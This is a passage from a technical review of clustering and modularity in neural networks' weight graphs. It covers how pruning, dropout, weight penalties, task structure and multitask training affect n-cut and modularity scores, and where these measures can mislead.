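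If pruning removes the two weights of 1 from the earlier four-neuron network, only edges ac and bd remain. The network then splits into two separate pairs, with an n-cut of 0. Swapping the two remaining weights leaves the pairs separate, so every topology-preserving shuffle also scores 0, and the network's clusterability comes entirely from which connections survived. An ordinary shuffle can move the connections, and it scores 0 only when the two edges share no neuron, which happens a third of the time.

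In the pruned MLPs that Filan and colleagues tested this way, the trained networks had lower n-cuts than their topology-preserving shuffles, so the strengths of the connections matter. The topology-preserving shuffles had lower n-cuts than the ordinary ones, so it also matters which connections survive pruning. The difference between the two kinds of shuffle was much larger with dropout. This fits the MLP results, where dropout had most of its effect after pruning. Dropout seems to arrange the weights so that removing the weakest ones removes connections between groups.

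Zhang's study of the DeiT-III image transformer repeats the comparison in a much larger network and at several levels of pruning. Its main pruning rule, Wanda, scores each of a neuron's incoming weights by multiplying the weight's size by the typical activation of the neuron it comes from, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. The model then trained for two more epochs to recover accuracy. The two gaps in the table are averages over the 12 MLP blocks.

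| Weights removed | Gap to ordinary shuffles | Gap to topology-preserving shuffles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 81.5% |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 81.7% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 81.6% |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.33 | 80.4% |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.36 | 76.9% |
| 90% | 1.03 | 0.48 | 61.5% |

The unpruned transformer had a gap of 0.27, so removing up to 30% of the weights had no effect on relative clusterability. Beyond 50%, the gap to ordinary shuffles grew quickly, while the gap to topology-preserving shuffles stayed near a third until the last step. Most of the clusterability that pruning added therefore came from which connections survived. When Zhang removed 70% of the weights by size alone, the two gaps were 0.48 and 0.39, so the choice of surviving connections contributed less than half as much as under the Wanda pruning rule.

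This is good support for the MLP result because it comes from a different architecture, a harder task and a model that someone else had trained, and because further training without pruning did not widen the gap. However, the largest gap was in a model that had lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy, and it varied from 0.22 in the ninth block to 1.77 in the fourth. Pruning also raised the share of clusters with less than 1% of a block's neurons from a fifth to about two-fifths.

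More clusterable weights did not make the transformer's decisions simpler. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decision about that object while every other node stayed at its average activation. These sets contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 15.8% in the models that had 70% or 90% of their weights removed and received the same recovery training.

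### L1 and L2 penalties

An L1 penalty does not act like pruning, even though it also thins out connections, and the effects of an L2 penalty are hardly more predictable. Filan and colleagues used a strength of 0.00005 for both. In this table, the number in brackets is how many of the five networks were more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled versions.

| Network and task | Penalty | N-cut before pruning | Shuffles | N-cut after pruning | Shuffles |
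|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | L1 | 9.06 (0) | 6.50 | 10.063 (0) | 2.72 |
| MLP, MNIST | L2 | 9.639 (1) | 9.387 | 8.335 (3) | 8.599 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L1 | 10.31 (0) | 5.30 | 9.31 (0) | 3.05 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L2 | 8.050 (5) | 10.252 | 10.754 (0) | 9.764 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | L1 | 5.294 (0) | 2.074 | 4.701 (0) | 0.741 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | L2 | 8.548 (0) | 2.104 | 8.701 (0) | 1.730 |
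| MLP, polynomials | L1 | 9.210 (3) | 9.278 | 6.665 (5) | 8.468 |
| MLP, polynomials | L2 | 8.115 (5) | 9.867 | 8.438 (5) | 9.800 |

No image classifier trained with an L1 penalty came close to having a lower n-cut than its shuffles. The penalty often lowered the network's n-cut, but it lowered the shuffles' n-cuts much more, to levels low enough to raise doubts about the comparison. Pruning brought the n-cut of the L1-trained MNIST MLPs back up, from 9.06 to 10.063, although it lowered the n-cut of every other group of MLPs trained on MNIST.

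Among the study's ordinary image classifiers, unpruned small CNNs trained with the L2 penalty had the largest gap from their shuffled copies. In these CNNs, 67% of a typical cluster's edge weight leads out of it, compared with 85% in the shuffled copies, and all five networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. After pruning, the same networks had an n-cut of 10.754, which is higher (less clustered) than that of their shuffles and that of pruned CNNs trained without any penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, the n-cut was 9.303 against 10.578 for the shuffles before pruning and 10.445 against 9.976 after it, so the reversal is not limited to one dataset.

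A possible explanation is that L2 leaves some neurons with almost no weight on any connection. The n-cut divides by a cluster's volume, so a group of neurons with very weak connections can count as a good cluster if its links to the rest of the network are weaker still. Pruning would then remove those neurons from the graph, and the low score would disappear. Something similar happened in the MLPs, where some L2-trained networks had an n-cut near zero because small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained such networks until the score was well above zero, so the L2 figures for MLPs leave out the most extreme cases. Whether weakly connected channels explain the CNN result is an open question.

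The last two rows of the table show that weight penalties can coexist with high relative clusterability. Here the MLP takes two numbers and outputs the values of 512 polynomials in them. Without a penalty, these networks scored 9.808 against 10.187 for their shuffles before pruning, and 8.009 against 9.301 after it. With either penalty, all five pruned networks still scored lower than all their shuffles, and the pruned L1 networks had the widest gap, 1.8. Before pruning, the L1 networks also had about seven times the test error of the networks trained without a penalty.

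Filan's dissertation calls the effects of L1 and L2 penalties on clusterability "irregular", which is fairer than Filan and colleagues' summary that, in MLP image classifiers, both penalties raise absolute clusterability before pruning but not after. Pruned MNIST MLPs had an n-cut of 8.335 with L2 and 8.880 without it (a lower n-cut means higher clusterability), and on Fashion-MNIST the n-cut was again slightly lower with L2. The study tried only one strength of each penalty, so it doesn't show whether a weaker or stronger one would have more regular effects. The two penalties differ more clearly in another kind of test. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) found that L1 confines each task to a compact set of weights, and that L2 does so much less.

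### Grouping neurons by what they do

All these scores come from the weights. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, varied the same three kinds of regularization but grouped hidden neurons by how similarly they function. They trained 270 small MLPs on MNIST, nine at each of 30 regularization settings. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Dropout ranged from 5% to 70%, the L1 penalty from 0.00001 to 0.01 and the L2 penalty from 0.00001 to 0.1. They discarded 21 networks with test accuracy below 80%, all trained with extreme regularization, and kept the other 249. Another 500 untrained networks served as a baseline.

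What makes two units similar is debatable, so Lange and colleagues used four measures:

| Measure | Two units are similar if | Looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | their activations vary together from image to image | inputs |
| Input sensitivity | the same small changes to the pixels affect both | inputs |
| Output sensitivity | small changes to either one shift the ten class scores in the same way | outputs |
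| Loss Hessian | the effect of one on the loss depends on the activation of the other | outputs |

All four take absolute values, so two units that always move in opposite directions count as similar. For covariance, for instance, the similarity of units i and j over K images is

Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ (hᵢ(xₖ) − mean of hᵢ)(hⱼ(xₖ) − mean of hⱼ)| / (K − 1)

where hᵢ(xₖ) is the activation of unit i on image k. Each measure also has a normalized version, Sᵢⱼ / √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), which runs from 0 to 1 and keeps a few highly variable units from dominating. That makes eight measures in all.

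The researchers then looked for the division of each layer with the highest modularity score Q. It has the same form as the Q that Watanabe and colleagues used, with similarity in place of links:

Q = Σ over clusters c of [Σ Ãᵢⱼ for i and j both in c − (Σ Ãᵢⱼ for i in c and any j)²]

Here Ãᵢⱼ is the similarity of units i and j divided by the total over all pairs, excluding each unit's similarity to itself. As before, the squared term is the share expected inside the cluster by chance. Putting every unit into one cluster gives 1 − 1 = 0. Lange and colleagues concede that this definition of chance comes from the study of random graphs and is not obviously right for groups of units with similar functions.

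Finding the best division exactly is again infeasible, so they started with a spectral method and then repeatedly moved single units between clusters, mostly keeping changes that raised Q. The search also determined the number of clusters, which was rarely more than six.

Before running the experiments, they wrote down four predictions. All four failed to some degree.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
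| Dropout lowers Q, by spreading each function over many units | Dropout raised Q, and by more than either penalty |
| L2 has hardly any effect on Q | L2 raised Q modestly |
| L1 raises Q, by thinning out connections between groups | The effect was surprisingly weak and resembled that of L2 |
| All eight measures give similar results | Both the trends and the clusters differed between measures |

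L2 was expected to have little effect because the sum of squared weights stays the same when a layer's activations are rotated into new combinations, whereas clusters depend on the individual units. Over the ranges tested, L1 and L2 left networks with similar shares of weights close to zero, which may explain why their results were similar.

Dropout's effect was strongest for the input-based measures, and stronger in the first hidden layer than in the second. The number of clusters hardly changed, so Q must have risen because the contrast between clusters grew. For example, in a layer of four units, suppose units 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, units 3 and 4 also have 0.8, and every other pair has 0.2. Two-thirds of all similarity then falls inside the two clusters, compared with the half expected by chance, so Q is 0.17. If the similarity inside the clusters rises to 1 and the rest falls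 to 0.1, Q doubles to 0.33. The two clusters still have the same members, but the units in each are now copies of each other.

Lange and colleagues think that dropout produces groups of near-duplicate units. Because dropout can remove a unit at any training step, it helps to have another that supplies nearly the same information to the next layer. These groups would raise the modularity score Q without any added division of labour. Lange and colleagues say that this "has little to do with the common-sense definition" of a module.

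Similarity measures based on inputs mostly agreed with one another about which units belong together, and so did measures based on outputs. The two families agreed little with each other, even though all eight measures were applied to the same layer of the same network. Training did not cause this disagreement, which was already present in untrained networks and decreased slightly with training. Two units can therefore respond to the same images and still affect the network's answer differently, so a report that a layer "has clusters" means little unless it specifies the kind of similarity used.

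### Do near-copies explain the weight-graph result?

Lange and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also explain why dropout makes weight graphs more clusterable, but they did not test this. They did not compute an n-cut, and Filan and colleagues did not look for redundant copies.

Duplicating neurons can, in principle, be enough to make a network significantly clusterable, even one that could not be so under any arrangement of its original weights. If the four-neuron network is treated as part of two adjacent hidden layers and each neuron is given an exact copy, halving all the weights keeps the sums that reach the second layer the same. The larger network has eight neurons and 16 edges, half of them three times as strong as the rest, and its best n-cut is still 0.5. A third of all arrangements of the original network scored 0.5, but only 18 of the copied network's 12,870 possible arrangements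 do, and none scores lower. The copied network would therefore have a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles about 93% of the time.

The pruned MNIST networks fit this account fairly well. Dropout lowered the n-cut of the trained networks but barely changed the average n-cut of their shuffled versions. Duplication would produce this pattern, but real modules would too.

Some of the evidence from Lange and colleagues also fits poorly with the idea that dropout produces clusters by making neurons copy one another. Two neurons need similar outgoing connections as well as similar incoming ones to act as copies in the weight graph, so clusters based on inputs should largely coincide with clusters based on outputs. They rarely did, and the moderate agreement that did appear came with strong L1 penalties, not with dropout. However, these networks were unpruned, and dropout has its largest effect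 on the n-cut after pruning. Zhang's transformer experiments do not test the idea, because they varied pruning but not dropout. Dropout is a form of noise, but this does not settle the question either, because noise can favour modules as well as copies. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular tasks found non-modular solutions when their neurons had no noise or only additive noise.

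A direct test, requiring little compute, would be to merge hidden neurons with nearly identical activations in MLPs trained with dropout, sum their outgoing weights, and compare each smaller network with shuffled versions of itself. If the extra gap disappeared, the clusters in dropout-trained networks would be mostly redundancy. If it remained, there would be better reason to look for a separate function in each cluster.

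## Experiments that vary the data and the task

Clusters appear even in MLPs trained without dropout, pruning or weight penalties, so something more basic in training must produce them. The optimizer might produce them just by updating the weights many thousands of times, whatever the data. They might also result from learning itself, whatever the network learns. Or they might reflect a division in the task, with one group of neurons for each part. Experiments with noise, paired images and mixed datasets help to tell these explanations apart, as do networks that neuroscientists have trained on many tasks at once.

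### Random images with random labels

Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on images with random pixels and random labels to separate the effects of the optimizer from those of learning. A network could only get the labels right by memorizing them. With 60,000 images, the networks' accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%. With 3,000 images, all the networks without dropout memorized every label.

| Random images | Dropout | Training accuracy | N-cut after pruning | Shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
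|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | no | 10.1% | 9.336 | 9.326 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 | yes | 10.2% | 9.312 | 9.316 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000, for 1,000 epochs | no | 10.1% | 9.332 | 9.331 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000, for 1,000 epochs | yes | 10.1% | 9.299 | 9.305 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000 | no | 100% | 8.746 | 9.154 | 10 of 10 |
| 3,000 | yes | 21.3% | 8.82 | 8.984 | 6 of 10 |

The networks that learned nothing had an average n-cut of about 10.3 before pruning, the same as untrained networks. Pruning lowered it to 9.3, but it did the same to copies with shuffled weights, so the drop comes entirely from the weights that pruning set to zero. Training for 1,000 epochs instead of 20 made no difference. The optimizer therefore does not produce clusters by itself in these MLPs.

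The networks that memorized 3,000 labels had an average n-cut of 10.093 before pruning, below the range for untrained networks. After pruning, their n-cut was 0.41 below that of their shuffles. The gap was 0.30 for networks trained on MNIST and 0.35 for those trained on Fashion-MNIST, so memorizing noise made the weights at least as clustered, relative to shuffles, as learning to recognize digits or clothes.

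More training cannot explain this. The memorizing networks trained for 100 epochs before pruning, compared with 20 for the networks that learned nothing, but they had so few images that, at the study's usual batch size of 128, they made only about a quarter as many weight updates. Another difference is that Filan and colleagues kept the 3,000 examples in the same order in every epoch to make them easier to memorize. They did not test whether the fixed order affects the n-cut.

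Dropout makes pruned MLPs more clusterable on real images, but it made them less clusterable in this experiment. It mostly prevented memorization, and only six of the ten networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions. The training accuracy of 21.3% may understate what these networks had learned, because the researchers may have measured it with some neurons switched off. That would explain why the dropout networks trained on MNIST have lower accuracy on the training data than on the test data.

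This is a problem for the idea that clusters mirror parts of the task, because random images have no parts. Learning 3,000 unrelated labels could instead be seen as the most separable task of all, since different neurons can store different labels, but the n-cut doesn't show whether the networks did that. Counting unrelated facts as parts would also mean that nearly any dataset has parts, so the hypothesis would no longer predict much.

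### Pairs of images

A more direct test compares two tasks, only one of which requires a network to work out two things separately. Filan and colleagues squeezed two MNIST digits to half their width and put them side by side in one image. In the "halves-same" dataset, both digits belong to the same class, which is the label. In "halves-diff", the digits are unrelated and the label is the last digit of their sum, so a 7 beside a 5 has the label 2. They made the same two datasets from Fashion-MNIST, using the number assigned to each class of clothing.

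In halves-diff, the network has to recognize both digits, because every answer is equally likely given only one of them. Neurons that read the left half don't need input from those that read the right half until the final addition. In halves-same, either half is enough to determine the answer, and neurons can combine evidence from both halves from the start. Two separate groups of neurons would also work in halves-same, but the task does less to encourage them.

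For CNNs, the researchers put the two images in separate input channels, like the red and green parts of a colour photograph. A convolutional channel covers the whole image, so placing the digits side by side would not encourage different channels to specialize in different digits. A positive gap in the table means the trained networks had a lower average n-cut than their shuffles.

| Network and images | Pruned | N-cut, same | N-cut, diff | Gap, same | Gap, diff |
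|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST halves | no | 10.041 | 9.874 | 0.063 | 0.438 |
| MLP, MNIST halves | yes | 8.923 | 8.460 | 0.113 | 0.721 |
| MLP, Fashion halves | no | 9.782 | 9.881 | 0.137 | 0.365 |
| MLP, Fashion halves | yes | 8.447 | 8.637 | 0.353 | 0.409 |
| CNN, MNIST stack | no | 10.702 | 10.548 | −0.023 | 0.035 |
| CNN, MNIST stack | yes | 10.347 | 10.225 | −0.378 | −0.206 |
| CNN, Fashion stack | no | 10.701 | 10.524 | 0.002 | 0.043 |
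| CNN, Fashion stack | yes | 10.328 | 9.953 | −0.219 | 0.037 |

In all eight comparisons, the networks that had to use two unrelated images were more clusterable relative to their shuffles. The effect was large for MNIST halves, where the gap grew six- or sevenfold, and small for pruned Fashion halves. All the halves-diff networks were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffles, before and after pruning. The CNNs moved in the same direction, but most were still about as clusterable as their shuffles or less so. Only four of the ten stack-diff CNNs were more clusterable than all their shuffles before pruning, and none were afterwards.

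Absolute clusterability is less consistent. Filan and colleagues write that the halves-diff networks are not more absolutely clusterable than the halves-same ones, but their table shows that they are for MNIST. For Fashion-MNIST the n-cut rose slightly, so the two unrelated images did not make the weights easier to divide. The gap between the networks and their shuffles widened only because the n-cut of the shuffles rose more, which means the images changed the distribution of the weights in a way that would otherwise have made them harder to divide.

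The main confound is task difficulty. Before pruning, test accuracy fell from 99% on MNIST halves-same to 93% on halves-diff, and from 94% to 72% on the Fashion versions. Ordinary MNIST falls between the two MNIST versions in both accuracy and relative clusterability, as we would expect if harder tasks produced larger gaps. However, the pruned Fashion halves-diff networks had the lowest accuracy of all the pruned MLPs but a much smaller gap than the MNIST halves-diff networks (0.41 against 0.72). Difficulty could therefore explain part of the results, but not all of them.

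The n-cut also does not show whether the clusters match the two halves. About half of an MLP's weights connect the pixels to the first hidden layer, so separating left from right in that layer alone could lower the n-cut considerably. That separation would be real, but much shallower than a split into two modules that each recognize a digit.

### Polynomials and mixed datasets

The polynomial task also has parts by design. Each output is the sum of a different subset of nine terms: 1, x, y, xy, x², y², x²y, xy² and x²y². Filan and colleagues expected the network to compute the terms somewhat independently and combine them at the end. Without a weight penalty, the gap between the pruned networks and their shuffles was more than four times as large as for MNIST.

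This weakly supports the separable-parts hypothesis. The polynomial networks also differ from the image networks in having two inputs and 512 outputs instead of 784 and 10, and in minimizing a different measure of error. The experiment had no control task with the same number of inputs and outputs but no common terms. It is also unclear why computing the terms separately would give such a low n-cut. Every term except the constant contributes to 256 of the 512 outputs, so a group of neurons that computed only x²y would still need strong connections to half of the output layer.

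The clearest evidence against the hypothesis comes from mixing two datasets, MNIST and LINES. LINES consists of images of white vertical lines, labeled with the number of lines. If different regions of a network specialize in different types of input, a network trained on both datasets should have a lower n-cut than one trained on either alone. The table gives the averages for pruned networks.

| Training images | N-cut without dropout | N-cut with dropout |
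|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.880 | 8.350 |
| LINES | 7.361 | 6.85 |
| Both, with all ten labels used for each | 7.955 | 6.933 |
| Both, with labels 0–4 for lines and 5–9 for digits | 8.26 | 7.779 |

Both mixtures had n-cuts between those of their components. Giving each type of image its own labels led to a higher n-cut than sharing the labels did, although it should have made separate processing easier because the two types then share no outputs.

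Filan and colleagues did not compare these networks with shuffled copies, so the result concerns only absolute clusterability, which was also the less consistent measure for paired images. The dropout results are particularly hard to interpret because the networks trained on LINES classified 91% of training images correctly but only 30% of test images. Still, the prediction was clear and it failed, possibly because a mixture presents only one type of image at a time, so the same neurons can process both types, whereas halves-diff requires the network to process two images at once.

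Separable data may affect what clusters do more than whether they form. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) started with networks that had built-in modules and varied the environment and the connections between modules. The modules took on different functions only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable. Structural modules generally did not guarantee specialization, except at extreme levels of separation.

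### Networks that learn many tasks

Neuroscientists have studied richer separable tasks using recurrent networks, in which neurons also connect to one another and activity at one moment affects activity at the next. This allows a network to retain information about an input after it disappears. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained each network on 20 tasks like those used in animal experiments, with an extra input to specify the task. In one task, for example, the network must respond in the direction of a stimulus, and in another it must respond in the opposite direction after the stimulus has disappeared.

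Many of these tasks share components, such as remembering a direction or reversing it. After training, Yang and colleagues found that the neurons had formed clusters, each of which took part in a set of related tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, repeated the experiment with 15 of the tasks and a finer measurement. They divided each task into periods, such as seeing the stimulus, remembering it and responding. For each neuron i and period p they then computed

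Vₚᵢ = (variance of neuron i's activity across stimuli in period p) / (the largest such variance for neuron i in any period)

A neuron that helps remember directions has a high value in memory periods and a low value elsewhere. Neurons with similar profiles of these values form a cluster, so the clusters are based on activity, not weights.

Driscoll and colleagues trained three networks at each of 48 settings, which varied the architecture, the activation function and the initial weights. Mostly the same task periods grouped together across settings, and the trained networks resembled one another more than they resembled untrained ones. This is good evidence that the grouping comes from learning the tasks and not from the network's design or the format of its inputs.

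However, whether individual neurons specialize depends on the activation function. Networks had clear clusters when their activations could not be negative. When activations could also be negative, the networks still kept the same computations apart, but in combinations of neurons. Two patterns of activity do not interfere if multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding the products gives zero. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) meet this condition even though each uses both neurons. Patterns without negative values meet it only if no neuron is active in both, so networks without negative activations need separate neurons to keep two computations apart. This may partly explain why Marschall and colleagues (2026) describe multitask recurrent networks as spreading each task across many neurons.

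Lesions suggest that the clusters affect how the network performs its tasks. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced a cluster that was most active during delayed responses, performance got worse only on tasks with a delayed response. Silencing a cluster active in reversal tasks hardly affected how the network processed tasks without a reversal. The researchers made all these lesions in one network of 128 neurons, and the boundaries between clusters were somewhat arbitrary. In two of the six examples, they silenced two neighbouring clusters together.

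The researchers also varied which tasks a network had already learned. They then trained it to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one, adjusting only the input that signals the task and keeping all other weights fixed. Networks that had practised one memory task and one reversal task learned the new task about as fast as networks that had practised all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never practised reversal learned it much more slowly or failed. This supports the idea that the reusable parts correspond to components of the tasks, because changing which components a network had practised changed how well it learned the new task.

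The experiments do not show that shared components cause the clusters to form. Showing this would require a comparison with equally difficult tasks that share no components. Driscoll and colleagues only hypothesize that the structure of the tasks explains the clusters, and they add that the learning process could also play a role.

Clusters of activity also do not imply clusters in the weights. *Growing Brains* (2023) reports that recurrent networks trained on such tasks have groups of neurons with similar activity, but these do not match the groups of strongly connected neurons. The groups matched only after the researchers added a training method designed to produce modules.

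### The number of tasks, the size of the network and its growth

In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) used the 20 tasks from Yang and colleagues and varied the number of tasks and the number of neurons. Recurrent neurons connect directly to one another, so Wu and Gu could compute the modularity score Q from the absolute values of the weights. Their chance level for a connection depends on the total weight out of the sending neuron and the total weight into the receiving neuron.

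With 64 neurons, the number of tasks had no apparent effect on Q. With 25 or 16 neurons, networks that learned more tasks had a higher Q. Wu and Gu interpret this as an adaptation that lets a small network reuse its limited circuits. But networks of these sizes also had difficulty learning the tasks, so a higher Q went with a heavier load and not clearly with better solutions. Wu and Gu also did not compare the networks with shuffled copies, so their result does not rule out that more tasks raised Q only by making the weights more uneven, without improving the networks' organization.

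Driscoll and colleagues found that networks nearly ten times larger, with no noise, still reused the same computations for two related tasks. This is compatible with the previous finding, despite the apparent conflict, because a network can reuse a computation without having clusters in its weights. Capacity may affect clustering more than it affects reuse.

In a second experiment, Wu and Gu compared two kinds of networks with 84 neurons. One kind started with 800 connections, and the other started with none and gained ten every 500 batches until it also had 800. The growing networks ended with a higher Q under all three rules for placing the connections. Both kinds ended with the same number of connections, so density at the end of training cannot explain the difference. But the growing networks had fewer connections for most of their training, so the experiment does not separate the effect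 of growth from that of learning with few connections.

*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same group, varied how the tasks were presented. Networks trained on several tasks at once were more modular than networks trained on one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Networks trained on the tasks incrementally were the most modular, and they kept their performance advantage when the researchers selectively pruned connections. (Changing goals can also produce modules in simulated evolution.) According to Shi and colleagues, the study also found that the pattern of connections in a modular network helped a network with fresh weights learn, particularly when capacity was limited. This finding is better evidence that modular structure is useful than a correlation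 between Q and the number of tasks.

Training on several tasks does not always produce strong specialization. Shi and colleagues trained MLPs to compute five functions of the same two inputs, including their sum and product, and measured how much each weight's importance was concentrated on one function. Their score runs from 0, when the important weights matter equally to all five functions, to 1, when each matters to only one. Without a weight penalty, the median scores for the three hidden-layer weight matrices were between 0.28 and 0.38 after 5,000 epochs. With a fairly strong L1 penalty, the median reached 0.88 in the deepest matrix. The networks had 900 hidden neurons for five small tasks, so the weak specialization without a penalty fits Wu and Gu's finding that extra tasks make little difference when a network has spare capacity.

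## What the weight-graph measure can get wrong

The n-cut depends only on a network's weights, which can vary in ways that have little to do with the network's organization. A few stray groups of neurons can lower the n-cut, and two networks that compute the same function can have different n-cuts. Some results also depend on how many clusters the researchers chose. Even if a network splits cleanly into groups, those groups may not perform different functions.

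### Small detached groups

Each cluster adds at most 1 to the n-cut, and a nearly isolated cluster adds almost 0. If nine of 12 clusters are nearly isolated, the n-cut can't be much above 3, even if the other three clusters hold almost all the neurons and have no structure. Dividing those neurons randomly into three clusters would add about two-thirds per cluster, for a total of about 2.

Dividing by volume stops the algorithm from splitting off a single neuron, but it can still split off a strongly connected pair. If a weight of 3 joins two neurons and their weights to all other neurons sum to 0.3, the pair has a volume of 6.3 and adds only 0.3/6.3, or about 0.05, to the normalized cut.

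Detached groups probably explain one of the oddest results, which came from the pruned MNIST MLPs trained with an L1 penalty. These networks had an average n-cut of 10.063, close to that of an untrained network, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. The gap more likely arose because the shuffled copies broke into detached groups than because training arranged the weights in a remarkably unclustered way. An L1 penalty leaves a few strong weights among many tiny ones. In a trained network, the strong weights must form paths from the pixels to the outputs to be useful, but shuffling scatters them. In a large random graph where each neuron has one strong link on average, about one strong link in seven joins two neurons that have no other strong link, and every such pair is a nearly perfect cluster.

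This is an inference from the scores, but the arithmetic is consistent with it. If m of the 12 clusters are detached groups and the others divide the rest of the network at random, the n-cut is about 11 − m. A score of 2.72 would then require about eight detached groups, and the average of 0.741 for shuffled copies of the pruned VGGs trained with an L1 penalty would require about ten. A trained network compared with such a baseline looks unclustered however it is organized.

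The same thing can happen to the trained networks. It happened to the L2-trained MLPs that Filan and colleagues retrained because their n-cut was near zero. A score that low means 11 of the 12 clusters are tiny and the other contains everything else, so the score carries no information about the main body of the network.

Discarding those runs was reasonable but doesn't solve the problem. Filan and colleagues don't give a cut-off or the number of runs they discarded. A network with two or three detached groups would have stayed in the sample with a score two or three points too low. The rule also applied only to trained networks, so shuffled copies with very low scores stayed in the baseline. The paper's conclusion acknowledges that weight penalties sometimes produce "spuriously clusterable networks".

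The existing method removes only neurons with no connections. A fuller remedy would be to report the size of every cluster, as Zhang did for the image transformer, or to remove groups below some minimum volume from both the trained network and its shuffled copies before computing the score.

### Rescaling a neuron

A network's weight graph can change while the function it computes stays the same. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so if we multiply a hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives the same input as before. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) formally defines this "neuron-wise rescaling symmetry".

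A small network has inputs a and b, hidden neurons c and d, and outputs e and f. Each connection along the paths a–c–e and b–d–f has a weight of 3, and each of the four cross connections has a weight of 1. The natural division puts each path in its own cluster. Each cluster has a volume of 16 and a total outgoing edge weight of 4, so the n-cut is 4/16 + 4/16 = 0.5.

Rescaling neuron c by 10 changes its incoming weights to 30 and 10, and its outgoing weights to 0.3 and 0.1. The natural division now cuts edges with a total weight of 12.1, mostly because the cross connection from b to c has grown to 10. The volumes are 72.7 and 24.1, so the n-cut is 12.1/72.7 + 12.1/24.1, or about 0.67.

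| Division | N-cut before rescaling | N-cut after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c, e} and {b, d, f} | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} | 1 | 0.41 |

The best division now puts both inputs with neuron c. Its score is lower than the previous best, so the network appears more clusterable and has different clusters, although it still computes the same function. Comparing the n-cut with its value at initialization does not protect against this. Shuffling the weights does not either, because it redistributes the rescaled weights and so changes the baseline too.

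Filan and colleagues knew about the problem. They trained some networks with a penalty that rewards clusterability, and they expected that training could lower this penalty by rescaling weights, without making the network more modular "in any real sense". To prevent this, they rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias summed to 2. In the six-neuron example, this gives both versions the same weights, and the natural division scores 0.5 again. But they normalized weights only when training with the penalty, so they computed the n-cuts of ordinary networks from unnormalized weights.

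Nothing in ordinary training pushes neurons toward scales that distort the measure, so the distortion is probably smaller than in the example, but it may still bias comparisons between training methods. An L2 penalty is smallest for the rescaled version of a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. In the example, rescaling raises the sum of neuron c's squared weights from 20 to 1,000.1. A network trained with L2 could therefore differ in n-cut from one trained without it partly because its neurons have different scales. Normalizing the existing networks and measuring them again would show how much this matters, without any new training.

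Normalization would still leave an arbitrary choice, because fixing the size of the outgoing weights instead of the incoming ones gives a different graph. Another option is a measure in which the scaling factor cancels out. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) ranks neurons by the variance of their activation multiplied by the sum of their squared outgoing weights. Rescaling a neuron by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 and divides the squared weights by 100, so the ranking stays the same. If the ranking used variance alone, rescaling could put the neurons in any order. However, this measure needs data, and one attraction of the weight graph is that it doesn't. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), the same symmetry undermined earlier measures of how broad a minimum of the loss is.

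### The number of clusters

The table covers the pruned MLPs that Filan and colleagues tested with fewer than 12 clusters. It shows how many of the ten networks in each condition had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffles.

| Number of clusters | MNIST | MNIST, dropout | Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
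| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

With two clusters, none of the 40 networks passed the test. The researchers conjecture that the results hold for any number of clusters that is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons.

The test probably fails at two clusters because the algorithm separates earlier layers from later ones. If one cluster held the pixels and the first hidden layer, and the other held all later layers, the n-cut would be about 0.34, assuming the surviving weights had the same average size in every layer. The measured scores were between 0.31 and 0.33 for both the trained networks and their shuffles. Shuffling moves weights only within a layer, so it cannot change the n-cut of a division between layers. If this explanation is right, the two-cluster test does not measure modularity. A deep network would also have a division with a low n-cut before any training, which is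 another reason to distrust an n-cut without a baseline.

A more worrying problem is that the number of clusters sometimes changes the conclusion. With 12 clusters, none of the MLPs trained with dropout for 1,000 epochs on unlearnable random images beat all its shuffles. In the 2020 paper *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which used four clusters, three of ten did, whereas a network would do so by chance only about once in 321 attempts. The paper calls this result "somewhat ambiguous".

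Memorizing 3,000 random labels had opposite effects on absolute clusterability before pruning in the two papers. With 12 clusters, the n-cut of the memorizing networks was below the range for untrained networks. With four clusters, it averaged 2.464, just above the untrained range of 2.3 to 2.45. The papers used different numerical solvers for the eigenvectors, so the number of clusters may not fully explain the difference. The claim that memorization raises clusterability is better supported for pruned networks, where both papers agree.

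### Few runs and many tests

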